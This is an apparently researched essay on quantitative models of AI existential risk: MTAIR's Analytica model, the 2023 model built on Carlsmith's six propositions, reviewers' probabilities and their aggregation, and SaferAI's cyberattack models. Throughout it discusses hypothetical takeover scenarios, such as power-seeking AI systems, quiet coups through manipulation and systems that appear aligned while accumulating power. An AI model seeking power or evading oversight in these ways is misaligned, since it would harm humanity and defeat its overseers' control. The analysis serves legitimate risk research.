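One exchange under that post nearly produced a number. A reader suggested that several species with human-level intelligence might have evolved on Earth and died out without developing technology, perhaps because they had no hands. If so, evolving intelligence would take much less compute than the human case suggests. A team member replied that it would take more than ten such species, not very closely related, to reduce the estimate by even a factor of ten, and that this many would be very surprising. They added that intelligence and dexterity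 reinforce each other, since clever animals gain more from being able to make tools.

This is useful evidence about the "luck" term in the evolutionary anchor because it gives a rough limit, with a reason, on how far one argument could move the estimate. But the limit came from a member of the team, and the reader offered no probability.

The same reader proposed a route to HLMI that the team had not listed, which was to record the activity of human brains and train a neural network to imitate it. The team member answered that the category of other methods already covered it, but conceded that the model did not handle approaches between two routes well. Estimating probabilities for the existing nodes would not have revealed this structural weakness.

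### Who could open the model

In August 2021, the team hoped to release the model files once all the posts were out, "if not publicly, at least on request". When a reader asked under the final post whether the model was available, a team member answered that it was available privately. Anyone who obtained the file could have inspected the formulas and starting values with the free version of Analytica.

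Analytica also had a web version, which could have let people use the model without installing anything. The team had avoided it because it was "a bit clunky and buggy", but had heard that a major update would soon improve it. A public web version of the model would have been similar to the site the reader had proposed.

The expandable diagram does not seem to have been published, at least not anywhere readers could easily find it. After the summary report came out, a reader asked for a link to the diagram or an image sharp enough to read the node names, having found neither in the posts or the report. Nobody appears to have replied.

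Readers could therefore argue with the reasoning in the posts, and many comments did so productively. But without the file, they could not see a node's starting value, tell whether it was a considered estimate or just a placeholder to make the program run, or test which inputs most affected the result.

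## The 2023 model and the source of its expert estimates

In August 2023, the project published a second, far smaller model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023). This model left out the modules on hardware, takeoff and safety research. It had about 150 objects, built in Analytica, and centered on a single argument by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had divided the argument into six propositions and given each a probability. For expert opinion, the project used answers that Open Philanthropy had already collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

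Martin and colleagues described the new model as building on the project's conceptual map, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* had set out the year before. They did not explain why the project had changed its approach, but the new one avoided some of the old difficulties. The reviewers had all read the same argument, so the team did not have to negotiate a diagram with them or ask for more of their time. However, the new model was less detailed. It replaced nearly everything in the large model's treatment of timelines, from chip trends to the six routes to HLMI, with the probability that people will be able to build a certain kind of AI by 2070.

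The new model was also much easier to open, because it ran on a public website and a user needed only a browser.

### Carlsmith's six propositions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what they could do with more power over people and the world. Carlsmith worries that a system with a flawed objective may try to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective.

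Each proposition in his argument assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Proposition | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
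| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure is the product of all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Martin and colleagues list seven conditions instead of six because they separate the deployment of misaligned systems from the damage those systems do. Their model still requires six probabilities.

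Six yes-or-no propositions can be true or false in 64 combinations, so a full description would need 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needs only six because his argument counts just one combination as a catastrophe, the one in which all six propositions are true. But a catastrophe can also happen when one of them is false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treated 5 percent as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

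He gave short reasons for each number. He put incentives at 80 percent mainly because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very useful, for many tasks. The other 20 percent allows for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead. He gave the fifth proposition only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human control.

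Carlsmith wanted readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, but the note gives no new figures for the six steps, and the 2023 model uses his original figures.

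He also worried that people who estimate a long chain of steps may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. If every step gets 90 percent, six steps give 53 percent and twelve give 28 percent. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. But he had tried to make the two versions consistent, and he doubted the exercise removed much bias.

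### The reviewers and their answers

Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the reviews in December 2021. He added one by Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by Ben Levinstein in July 2023, which brought the number to twelve. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public. Martin and colleagues date the reviews to August 2022, which seems to be a slip for 2021. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, dated his review 10 August 2021 and described his views as those of about July. (Carlsmith added answers from 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, only in October 2023, after the model was out.)

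The table gives the answers in percent. The last column shows each reviewer's overall estimate, which does not have to equal the product of their answers for the six steps.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
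| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
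| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for every step. Nate Soares gave one for the first step, then replaced the other five with two of his own, each at 95 percent. David Wallace gave no figure for the last step. The anonymous computer scientist skipped the third and gave only limits for most of the others. Martin and colleagues report that some results are empty because certain reviewers were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided the problem. They do not say exactly which reviews the model contains.

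Open Philanthropy's instructions to reviewers were less demanding than those of a formal elicitation. It told them that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim". A footnote explained probabilities in terms of bets. If you think an event is less than 10 percent likely, you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die shows a 1 than when the event happens. Open Philanthropy wanted the answers partly to help Carlsmith improve his report, and nobody had asked the reviewers for inputs to a probabilistic model.

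The reviews also contain reasoning that is not reflected in the six numbers. Aschenbrenner gave only 20 percent to disempowerment because he expected many competing AI systems, companies and governments to keep each other in check, as they do now. He thought the danger depended on either a sudden leap by one system or long-lasting deception by many systems at once. Carlsmith replied that humans compete with one another too, but chimpanzees are still powerless relative to humans as a whole. He also thought many systems could be misaligned at the same time, for the obvious reason that nobody may have worked out how to align any of them.

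The large model could represent much of this dispute. Its takeoff modules covered whether capabilities would jump suddenly and whether many systems would have comparable power. The 2023 model shows that Aschenbrenner gave 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo 95 percent, but users have to read the reviews to find out why.

### From the answers to a curve

The calculation has four steps:

1. The user selects one or more reviewers, Carlsmith's original answers, or their own.
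2. For each proposition, the model takes the median of the selected answers, meaning the middle one when they are in order.
3. It fits a probability distribution around each median, with a spread that matches the reviewers' disagreement on that question.
4. It draws a value at random from each of the six distributions, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times.

The result is a second-order distribution because it gives probabilities for different estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Without the spread in step 3, the model would only multiply six numbers.

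The distribution in step 3 is a logit-normal. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, smaller probabilities have negative logits, and larger ones have positive logits. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so the model can put a bell curve around them and convert the results back to probabilities without getting any below 0 or above 1.

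Suppose, as an invented example, that three reviewers give a proposition probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their logits are −1.39, 0 and 1.39. The median answer is 0.5, so the bell curve is centred at 0, and its width is the standard deviation of the three logits, 1.39. About two thirds of the draws will have logits between −1.39 and 1.39, or probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If the computer draws a logit of 0.7, it converts this to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.7), or 0.67, and multiplies that by the values it has drawn for the other propositions.

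This method gives a lot of influence to extreme answers. In the published reviews, David Thorstad's 0.1 percent for the third proposition has a logit of −6.9, while every other numerical answer to that question has a logit between −1.7 and 1.4. Including his answer raises the standard deviation of the logits from about 1.1 to about 2.5. It has a much smaller effect on the median probability, which falls from 65 to 57.5 percent. The method can't handle a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whose logit is infinite.

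Martin and colleagues report several results, and each depends on the settings behind it.

| Answers used | Spread added | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's | None | 5% |
| The reviewers' median | None | 9.15% |
| The reviewers' medians | The reviewers' disagreement | Half of the curve below 1%, a tenth above 15% |
| Carlsmith's | Increased to the end of the plotted range | Median of about 0.75% |

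The guided tour in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives slightly different figures for the fitted curve, with a tenth of it above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. The article does not explain the difference between 15 and 17 percent. Both figures were read off graphs that the program draws from random samples, which could account for some of the difference.

The gap between 9.15 percent and 1 percent matters more, because someone could quote either as "the median" of the experts' views and the article does not put them side by side. The published answers suggest that 9.15 percent is the estimate of an imaginary person who gives the middle answer to every question, which is a version of the problem with averaging node by node. The median answers to Carlsmith's own six questions, counting every numerical answer and including those given as limits, are 70, 80, 57.5,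 65, 50 and 85 percent. Their product is 8.9 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's own six numbers first, for the nine reviewers with complete answers, gives a median of only 3.5 percent.

The fitted curve's six distributions are centred on the same kind of medians, but the spread around those medians makes the curve's own median far lower.

### Why a wider spread lowers the median

Two steps are enough to show the effect. Suppose that a catastrophe requires both and that each has a probability of 0.5, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.25. Now suppose the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, independently of the other. There are nine equally likely products:

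0.01, 0.05, 0.05, 0.09, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45, 0.45, 0.81

The median product is 0.09, but the average is still 0.25. A low value for either step makes the product low, so most products are below 0.25. The few large products, which come from high values for both steps, raise the average.

The effect is stronger with six steps. Martin and colleagues start from Carlsmith's six probabilities and gradually add the same amount of uncertainty, measured in logits, to each. The overall median falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent by the end of their plot, and would fall further with more uncertainty. The overall mean stays almost level, declining slightly because the model fixes the median of each step, not its mean. The mean of a logit-normal distribution moves towards 0.5 as the distribution widens, and four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 0.5.

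For the logit-normal distributions the authors use with Carlsmith's numbers, the median of a product falls as uncertainty grows. Their claim that this happens whatever the shape of the distributions is too strong. If each of the two steps is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, the median product is 0.25, the same as if both steps were exactly 0.5, while the average rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

They raised the subject because an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had added uncertainty to Carlsmith's six steps and found a lower risk. Martin and colleagues think this reduction is an illusion, because being less sure of the estimates doesn't make the world safer. Someone who has to act on a single probability of catastrophe should use the mean, which extra uncertainty barely changes. In the example above, someone deciding whether to pay for protection should still use 0.25. The median, 0.09,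 is the estimate you would be equally likely to end up above or below if you learned the right values.

The same arithmetic can matter for the Drake equation, which the article compares with Carlsmith's argument. The equation multiplies several uncertain factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed in 2018 that acknowledging the uncertainty in each factor makes an empty galaxy much less surprising. They asked how likely the number is to be below one, and extra uncertainty can raise that probability even when the average stays the same.

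The effect reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires two things to happen. If each has a probability of 0.5, survival has a probability of 0.25 and catastrophe 0.75. Adding the same uncertainty as before lowers the median for survival to 0.09 and so raises the median for catastrophe to 0.91, which makes the world appear more dangerous. The mean for catastrophe is still 0.75.

Rewording Carlsmith's propositions as negatives would not reverse the effect. If the claim that the systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage has a probability of 65 percent, its negative has a probability of 35 percent, and a catastrophe still requires all six negative statements to be false. The effect reverses only if survival depends on a whole list of successes, which is a different claim. Soares holds something like this view, because many groups may build dangerous systems and any one of them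 could cause a catastrophe. Others expect humanity to survive, as it has survived earlier threats, without meeting a particular list of conditions. Martin and colleagues thought people should be uncertain about which view is right. They suggested modeling the survival view and comparing the two models, but in 2023 they had only the one based on Carlsmith's propositions.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

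The mean stays the same only if the six draws are independent, which the model assumes. The paper acknowledges that the true covariances are probably not zero. When Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges for his own six numbers in 2021, he also noted that this missed some correlations.

The published reviews allow a rough check. For the nine reviewers with complete answers, multiplying the average probabilities for the six propositions gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2 percent, twice as much, because reviewers who are worried about one step tend to be worried about the others. Kokotajlo, for example, gave at least 75 percent to all six, a combination that independent draws seldom produce.

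The fitted curve therefore misrepresents the reviewers' views. Martin and colleagues interpret it as a 50 percent chance that an expert would put the risk below 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that an expert would put it above 15 percent. Of the twelve reviewers' own overall estimates, a third are below 1 percent and a quarter are above 15 percent. Twelve people are too few to establish the shape of expert opinion, but the curve seems to underrepresent the most worried reviewers, whose estimates contribute most to the mean.

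The propositions themselves can also depend on one another. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true, but the respondent has to imagine those conditions properly. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily that can go wrong. He discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail:

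- technical barriers to very powerful AI
- a ban on building it
- success in aligning it
- human oversight that can detect and disable dangerous systems

Someone with no information might give each layer a 50 percent chance of failing, which makes the risk 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. But some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI to watch other AI, so they are unavailable if alignment has already failed. When Grossi splits oversight evenly between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, oversight's chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the overall risk rises to 9.4 percent. If a third kind of oversight depends on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4 percent. The formula is the same in each case, and the risk rises only because the person has thought harder about what an earlier failure implies.

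Some kinds of dependence do not fit in a chain. In one of Grossi's examples, a frightening accident leads governments to cut AI research, but someone builds a powerful system anyway. Oversight is then harder because the research that would have supported it stopped. The attempted ban has changed the odds of a later step, but the model includes only whether the ban succeeded. Similarly, in Carlsmith's chain, a near-disaster might lead to better safety rules or to a rush for military AI, and the respondent has to combine both possibilities in one number.

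### Outside views and weights

Martin and colleagues had often met people who could find no particular flaw in the case for AI risk but distrusted it anyway, because abstract arguments with many steps are often wrong in unexpected ways. The authors took this seriously enough to give it a place in the model. They called Carlsmith's chain an inside view, because it examines the steps that lead to a catastrophe. An outside view instead asks how similar claims have fared. The article discusses five such comparisons:

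- New species. Humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent "second species" might dominate humans.
- Warnings of human extinction. Past ones have often been wrong, partly because people act on warnings.
- The most important century. If any given century is unlikely to decide humanity's future, a claim that this one will do so needs strong evidence.
- Futurism in general. Long-range forecasters rarely get feedback that would improve their methods.
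- Transformative technologies. Forecasters have often overestimated their effects.

People can dispute all of these. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no influence on how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI systems they build. On the other side, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argues that this period is unusual because economic growth can't continue at its present rate for more than a few thousand years before reaching physical limits.

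The user sums up these considerations in credences from 0 to 1, where 0 means they imply no risk and 1 means they imply certain catastrophe. The arguments themselves do not enter the calculation. Some appear in the diagram as nodes without values, and dashed arrows mark considerations that should influence only the user's thinking. The full diagram has the inside view in the top half, the outside view at the bottom left and the weighting at the bottom right. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, from a later project that aims to automatically extract arguments like Carlsmith's, reproduces the diagram.

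The user then sets three kinds of weight: one for Carlsmith's model relative to the outside view, one for each reviewer relative to the user's own answers, and one for each of two outside-view framings. The outside view as a whole always has a weight of 1, so a weight of 3 makes Carlsmith's model count three times as much. If, for example, Carlsmith's model gives 9 percent, the outside view gives 2 percent, and the 2023 model takes a simple weighted average, a weight of 3 produces (3 × 9 + 2) ÷ 4, or 7.25 percent. Equal weights produce 5.5 percent. Participants in a later workshop on the 2023 model recommended equal weights, which would give outside views more influence than the default did.

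This fills a gap in the 2021 plan, which proposed lowering confidence in the model's results but did not specify what would replace them. Any weight the user takes from the model now goes to a separate estimate. But neither past experience nor data determines the weights, so two people who agree on every proposition can still get different answers if one trusts this kind of argument more.

Users of the model may also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith said he had already tried to include outside-view doubts in his six probabilities, such as a feeling that specific visions of the future are generally wrong. A user who enters his numbers and then gives a large weight to a sceptical outside view discounts for those doubts again. The reviewers may have made similar allowances, which the model cannot separate out.

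### The case for building such models

Martin and colleagues thought the public debate about AI had become polarised, with people dismissing each other as "doomers" or "accelerationists". They argued that a model can help if other people can understand it, try their own assumptions in it and see the uncertainty in its results. Their main example is a decades-long dispute in California between oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen, marine biologists and government agencies over how to decommission the huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara. According to the article, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. Of the 22 organisations involved, 20 agreed on the same plan, and the state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously.

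This is one success, reported by people who favour the method. They do not mention projects in which a model failed to produce agreement, or discuss what else might have ended the dispute. The comparison with AI is also loose. The platforms already existed, and the organisations had to choose what to do with them. They could disagree about the value of marine life and still accept the same plan. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed mainly about what future machines will be like, which nobody can inspect yet. Although they had all read the same report, their overall estimates run from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

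The article describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and AI safety experts discussed AI risk and agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI, but still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that the disagreement came partly from general scepticism about arguments for catastrophic risk, which is one reason they added the outside views. A model can show that scepticism as a weight of 1 or 3, but the two sides would still need a way to argue about the weight.

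*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting AI risk as an academic activity and as possibly useful to companies. But it objects to governments imposing burdensome measures, such as limits on the open release of AI models, based on probabilities that reasonable people can reject. Martin and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that models would help estimate the value of policies. The 2023 model has no input for a policy, however, so a user who wants to know what a safety law would achieve has to guess how it would change the six probabilities and enter the new ones.

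## What users found unclear in the 2023 questions

Each of the six questions in the 2023 model has a short explanation, which appears when a user points at the question. A group of fellows from PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme, still found several questions hard to interpret when they discussed the model at a workshop. The organiser summarised the points that seemed valuable in a comment under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The comment leaves out the number of participants, the length of the discussion and the participants' probabilities. It is reasonable evidence that careful readers noticed ambiguities, but not of how much the ambiguities would have changed anyone's answers.

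MTAIR's team warned in 2021 that people who understand a term differently can give different probabilities without disagreeing about the future. Carlsmith likewise noted that people who disagree about one of his six propositions may not mean the same thing by it, although one person forming a view can keep to one interpretation throughout. The 2023 model takes the median of several people's answers to each question, so the answers it combines may not share one interpretation.

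### The trillion-dollar threshold

The fourth proposition is that some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by together causing more than $1 trillion of damage. For comparison, Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

The workshop participants considered several ways AI systems might take over. A system might improve very rapidly and seize power at once, or many automated systems that people depend on might fail together. A system that appears aligned might gain resources legally because people keep delegating power to it. AI systems might also stage a quiet coup, mostly through manipulation and economic pressure. Some of these scenarios could happen without an expensive disaster along the way, so the participants thought the threshold was an unnatural intermediate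 step.

Suppose a respondent accepts the first three propositions and, to use invented figures, gives a 30 percent chance of open failures that cost over a trillion dollars. She thinks 40 percent of those would end in the disempowerment of humanity. She also gives a separate 20 percent chance of a quiet takeover without such damage. If she takes the threshold literally, she answers 30 and 40 percent, which multiply to 12 percent. If she counts a quiet takeover as high-impact, she answers 50 and 64 percent, for a product of 32 percent. Carlsmith's word "say" favours the second reading, but a respondent could easily miss it.

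The participants also wondered whether the trillion dollars should include spending on defence. If governments spend $1.2 trillion to protect themselves from AI systems that have done $200 billion of damage, the proposition is true only if defence spending counts.

### What "alignment is hard" leaves open

Carlsmith's third proposition compares how hard it is to build safe and dangerous APS systems, but it does not specify how many of each kind people will build. The participants took it to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. They thought this reading was the best way to make the whole argument logically valid.

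On this interpretation, a careful project may have aligned its systems while a reckless competitor has not. Anyone answering the fourth question therefore has to consider several very different scenarios. Aligned systems might already be helping to defend people, or there might be none, but early accidents might have led to a strong response. A misaligned system might also appear and improve too quickly for any response, or capabilities might grow slowly while every system is misaligned. The answer is an average over these scenarios, weighted by their likelihood. Ben Levinstein, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, had also wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems.

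Two kinds of world are enough to show the difficulty. Imagine that Dana and Tom agree on these invented probabilities:

| | Some APS systems are aligned | No APS systems are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage above $1 trillion | 30% | 90% |
| Disempowerment, if that damage occurs | 10% | 80% |

They disagree only about which world to expect if alignment is hard. Dana gives the first world 80 percent, and Tom gives it 20 percent. Their answers to the fourth question are:

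Dana: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

Tom: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78

The fifth question assumes that the damage has happened, which is evidence that there are no aligned systems, so Dana should lower her probability for the first world from 80 to 57 percent. Her answer is then 40 percent, and Tom's is 75 percent. The chance of both damage and disempowerment is 17 percent for Dana and 58 percent for Tom. In the model, they would appear to disagree about damage and disempowerment, although they would agree about both if they knew which world they were in. If Dana forgot to adjust her probability, she would answer 24 percent to the fifth question, and her chance of both would fall to 10 percent.

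Dana and Tom at least mean the same thing by "alignment is hard". Suppose two other people agree about everything, including a 50 percent chance that all deployed APS systems are aligned, a 30 percent chance that only some are, and a 20 percent chance that none are. One counts the proposition as true if any system is misaligned, and the other counts it as true only if all of them are.

| | True if any system is misaligned | True only if all are misaligned |
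|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 50% | 20% |
| Damage above $1 trillion | 54% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 57% | 80% |
| All three | 15% | 14% |

Their final figures are close, but their answers to the individual questions are far apart. The median answers, which with two people are the averages, are 35, 72 and 68 percent. These multiply to 17 percent, higher than either person's own result. The 2023 model would also treat the gaps between their answers as disagreement among experts and widen its fitted distributions accordingly.

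### What counts as an APS system

The participants agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague. Carlsmith had acknowledged that the standard was imprecise, since the abilities that bring power depend on the surrounding society and technology. He had also chosen to include some systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubted that any threshold could capture every dangerous system and no others. Four of his twelve reviewers questioned some part of the definition of APS systems or asked for more clarity about planning or strategic awareness.

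The order in which AI systems acquire these properties also affects the risk. If strategic awareness comes before advanced planning, systems might manipulate people, but not much better than humans can. The participants thought this could serve as a warning and reduce the overall danger. If advanced capabilities come first, a system with little understanding of its situation might still take a single disastrous action, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon. That system would not meet Carlsmith's definition, so his chain would not include the catastrophe.

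The definition caused confusion in one of the reviews. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares quoted Carlsmith's three criteria but used his own concept instead, that of systems able to reason long and deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies. He accepted that this choice might explain some of their apparent disagreement. He also suspected that Carlsmith would not count a system that always deferred to humans as an agentic planner. Carlsmith replied that he would, because even a perfect butler makes plans in pursuit of objectives. Soares misjudged this with the definition in front of him, so a user who has read only a pop-up description is likely to have more trouble.

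Another problem with the first question is that most published forecasts are about transformative AI, or about AGI as defined by tests such as a demanding version of the Turing test, rather than APS systems. A machine that matched people at every task requiring less than a minute of thought might count as AGI under some definitions, yet have almost none of the abilities of an APS system. According to the workshop comment, Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably arrive before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett expects AGI first. The participants worried that people would start from an AGI forecast and adjust it too little.

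Carlsmith based his own 65 percent for the first proposition partly on forecasts of other milestones, including an estimate of more than 65 percent for transformative AI by 2070. He also cited a 2017 survey of AI experts, whose answers depended heavily on the wording. The experts gave a median probability of more than 30 percent, or more than 50 percent with a different question format, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, they gave only 3 or 10 percent. Carlsmith called these views inconsistent and advised against giving the numbers much weight.

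Users of the 2023 model can also choose their own time frame, because the calculation does not depend on it. But the reviewers all answered for 2070. A user who answers for 2100 and gives some weight to the reviewers' answers is averaging the probabilities of two different events.

### Reviewers who left answers blank

Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps, which left gaps in the data. Soares, Wallace and the anonymous computer scientist together left seven of the 72 possible answers blank. Five of these were Soares's, because he used a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. His two answers of 95 percent were to questions from that version.

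Leaving out these reviewers would change the results, because they include the most worried person in the group and one of the two least worried. The average of all twelve overall estimates is about 17 percent, counting Soares as 77 and the computer scientist as 0, and about 14 percent without the three incomplete reviews. The median changes less, from about 2.8 to 3.5 percent.

Reviewers who did answer may also have misunderstood a question. The computer scientist put the chance that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe far below 0.1 percent, while nobody else who answered went below 50 percent. According to a note in the published table, this reviewer may have misinterpreted the proposition. Perhaps the reviewer estimated the chance of the whole chain of events, instead of assuming the first five steps and estimating only the last. Another note concerns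 the same reviewer's first answer, which could mean either more than 99 percent or more than 0.99 percent.

Nine of the twelve reviewers answered every question, so most could use the format. But they may still have understood the questions differently from one another. A blank answer is in some ways more useful, because the model's builders then know to ask why.

### Splitting, merging or replacing the questions

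Several participants suggested splitting the third proposition into the likelihood that people build misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted the model to be clearer about how detecting misalignment would affect decisions to deploy.

The split would help the two people who read "alignment is hard" differently. Dana and Tom would still have to average over two worlds unless they also answered the questions on damage and disempowerment separately for each one, which would take nine probabilities instead of six. Adding a yes-or-no question about whether anyone detects the misalignment, with separate later answers for each case, would bring the total to 15. At two minutes each, 15 answers would take half an hour, which seems worthwhile for learning what people disagree about. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, wanted a separate variable for warning shots,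 meaning early failures that alert people to the danger. Adding it in the same way would require 27 probabilities. But the anonymous software engineer had asked for a simpler argument with less detail.

The participants proposed clarifying "advanced capabilities" by naming more measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda, but they disagreed about which capabilities were most critical. Carlsmith had warned that overly precise wording can leave out relevant scenarios. For example, a question that mentioned only hacking would exclude a system that gained power by persuasion. Another comment under the 2023 article suggested listing scenarios for each step, such as damage through autonomous weapons or economic disruption. Including quiet takeovers in that list would make the trillion-dollar question easier to answer consistently.

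The participants proposed giving outside-view arguments the same weight as Carlsmith's model. They noted that financial markets did not seem to expect transformative AI soon, and that the arguments about alignment had not received wide scrutiny. Both observations date from 2023, so a user would need to check whether they still hold. Equal weighting may be a sensible response to doubts about the whole argument, but it does not make any of the six questions clearer. It also gives half the total weight to credences based on broad historical comparisons, which are harder to interpret than Carlsmith's six propositions.

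Martin and colleagues suggested a shorter chain of three questions: when AGI will arrive, whether alignment is hard, and how likely a takeover is if an APS system is misaligned. This removes the trillion-dollar threshold, but it brings back the confusion between AGI and APS systems, and the last question has to cover every kind of world at once.

Carlsmith's three-step version avoids the first problem by asking about APS systems throughout. It also allows a small consistency check. Because it does not require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage, it covers every catastrophe in the six-step version and some others, so its probability should be at least as high. But before rounding, his three answers multiply to 4.6 percent and his six answers to 5.1 percent. Carlsmith considered differences of this size to be noise, and raising the last of his three answers from 20 to 23 percent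 would remove the discrepancy. The reviewers each had only one set of answers, so they could not make this check.

The article also suggested building a second model, in which survival requires success in technical alignment, decisions about deployment, and coordination. If someone gives each of these a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the probability of survival is 22 percent and that of catastrophe is 78 percent. Someone who had reached a 5 percent chance of catastrophe through Carlsmith's questions would then have to revise some of their answers or conclude that humanity could survive without all three successes. The participants thought Carlsmith's model was biased towards optimism, but they did not want to replace it with one biased towards pessimism. Using both would take nine questions, the same number as the basic split, and would test a person's overall estimate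 as well as the individual steps. Neither set of questions would cover catastrophes caused by rapid social or technological change without any AI system seeking power, which the participants thought Carlsmith's model also neglected.

Martin and colleagues also said that a range of difficulty levels, each with its own chance of success, could replace the yes-or-no question about alignment. This would represent the disagreement between Dana and Tom more directly, but respondents would need to agree on what each level meant.

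The reviewers' answers apply only to Carlsmith's original wording. If the project changed a question substantially, it would have no expert estimates for the new version until it asked people again.

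## Later attempts to fill AI risk models node by node

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers put new questions to outside experts and built models from the answers, though for much narrower risks than MTAIR's. The most complete attempt came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its team described the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* in December 2025 and applied it to cyberattacks in a companion paper. (The advisers it thanked included Seth Baum, co-author of the 2016 forerunner of MTAIR's diagram.)

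### One attack at a time

Each SaferAI model covers a single scenario, with one kind of attacker, target and attack. The lists the team suggests for cyberattacks give 560 combinations. It modelled nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit that steals missile designs. In each of them, the risk is the expected damage per year:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

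Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, that 2 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI brings in 20 percent more groups, lets each group make 50 percent more attempts, raises the success rate to 3 percent and increases the damage from each success by 10 percent, the total almost triples, to $59 million.

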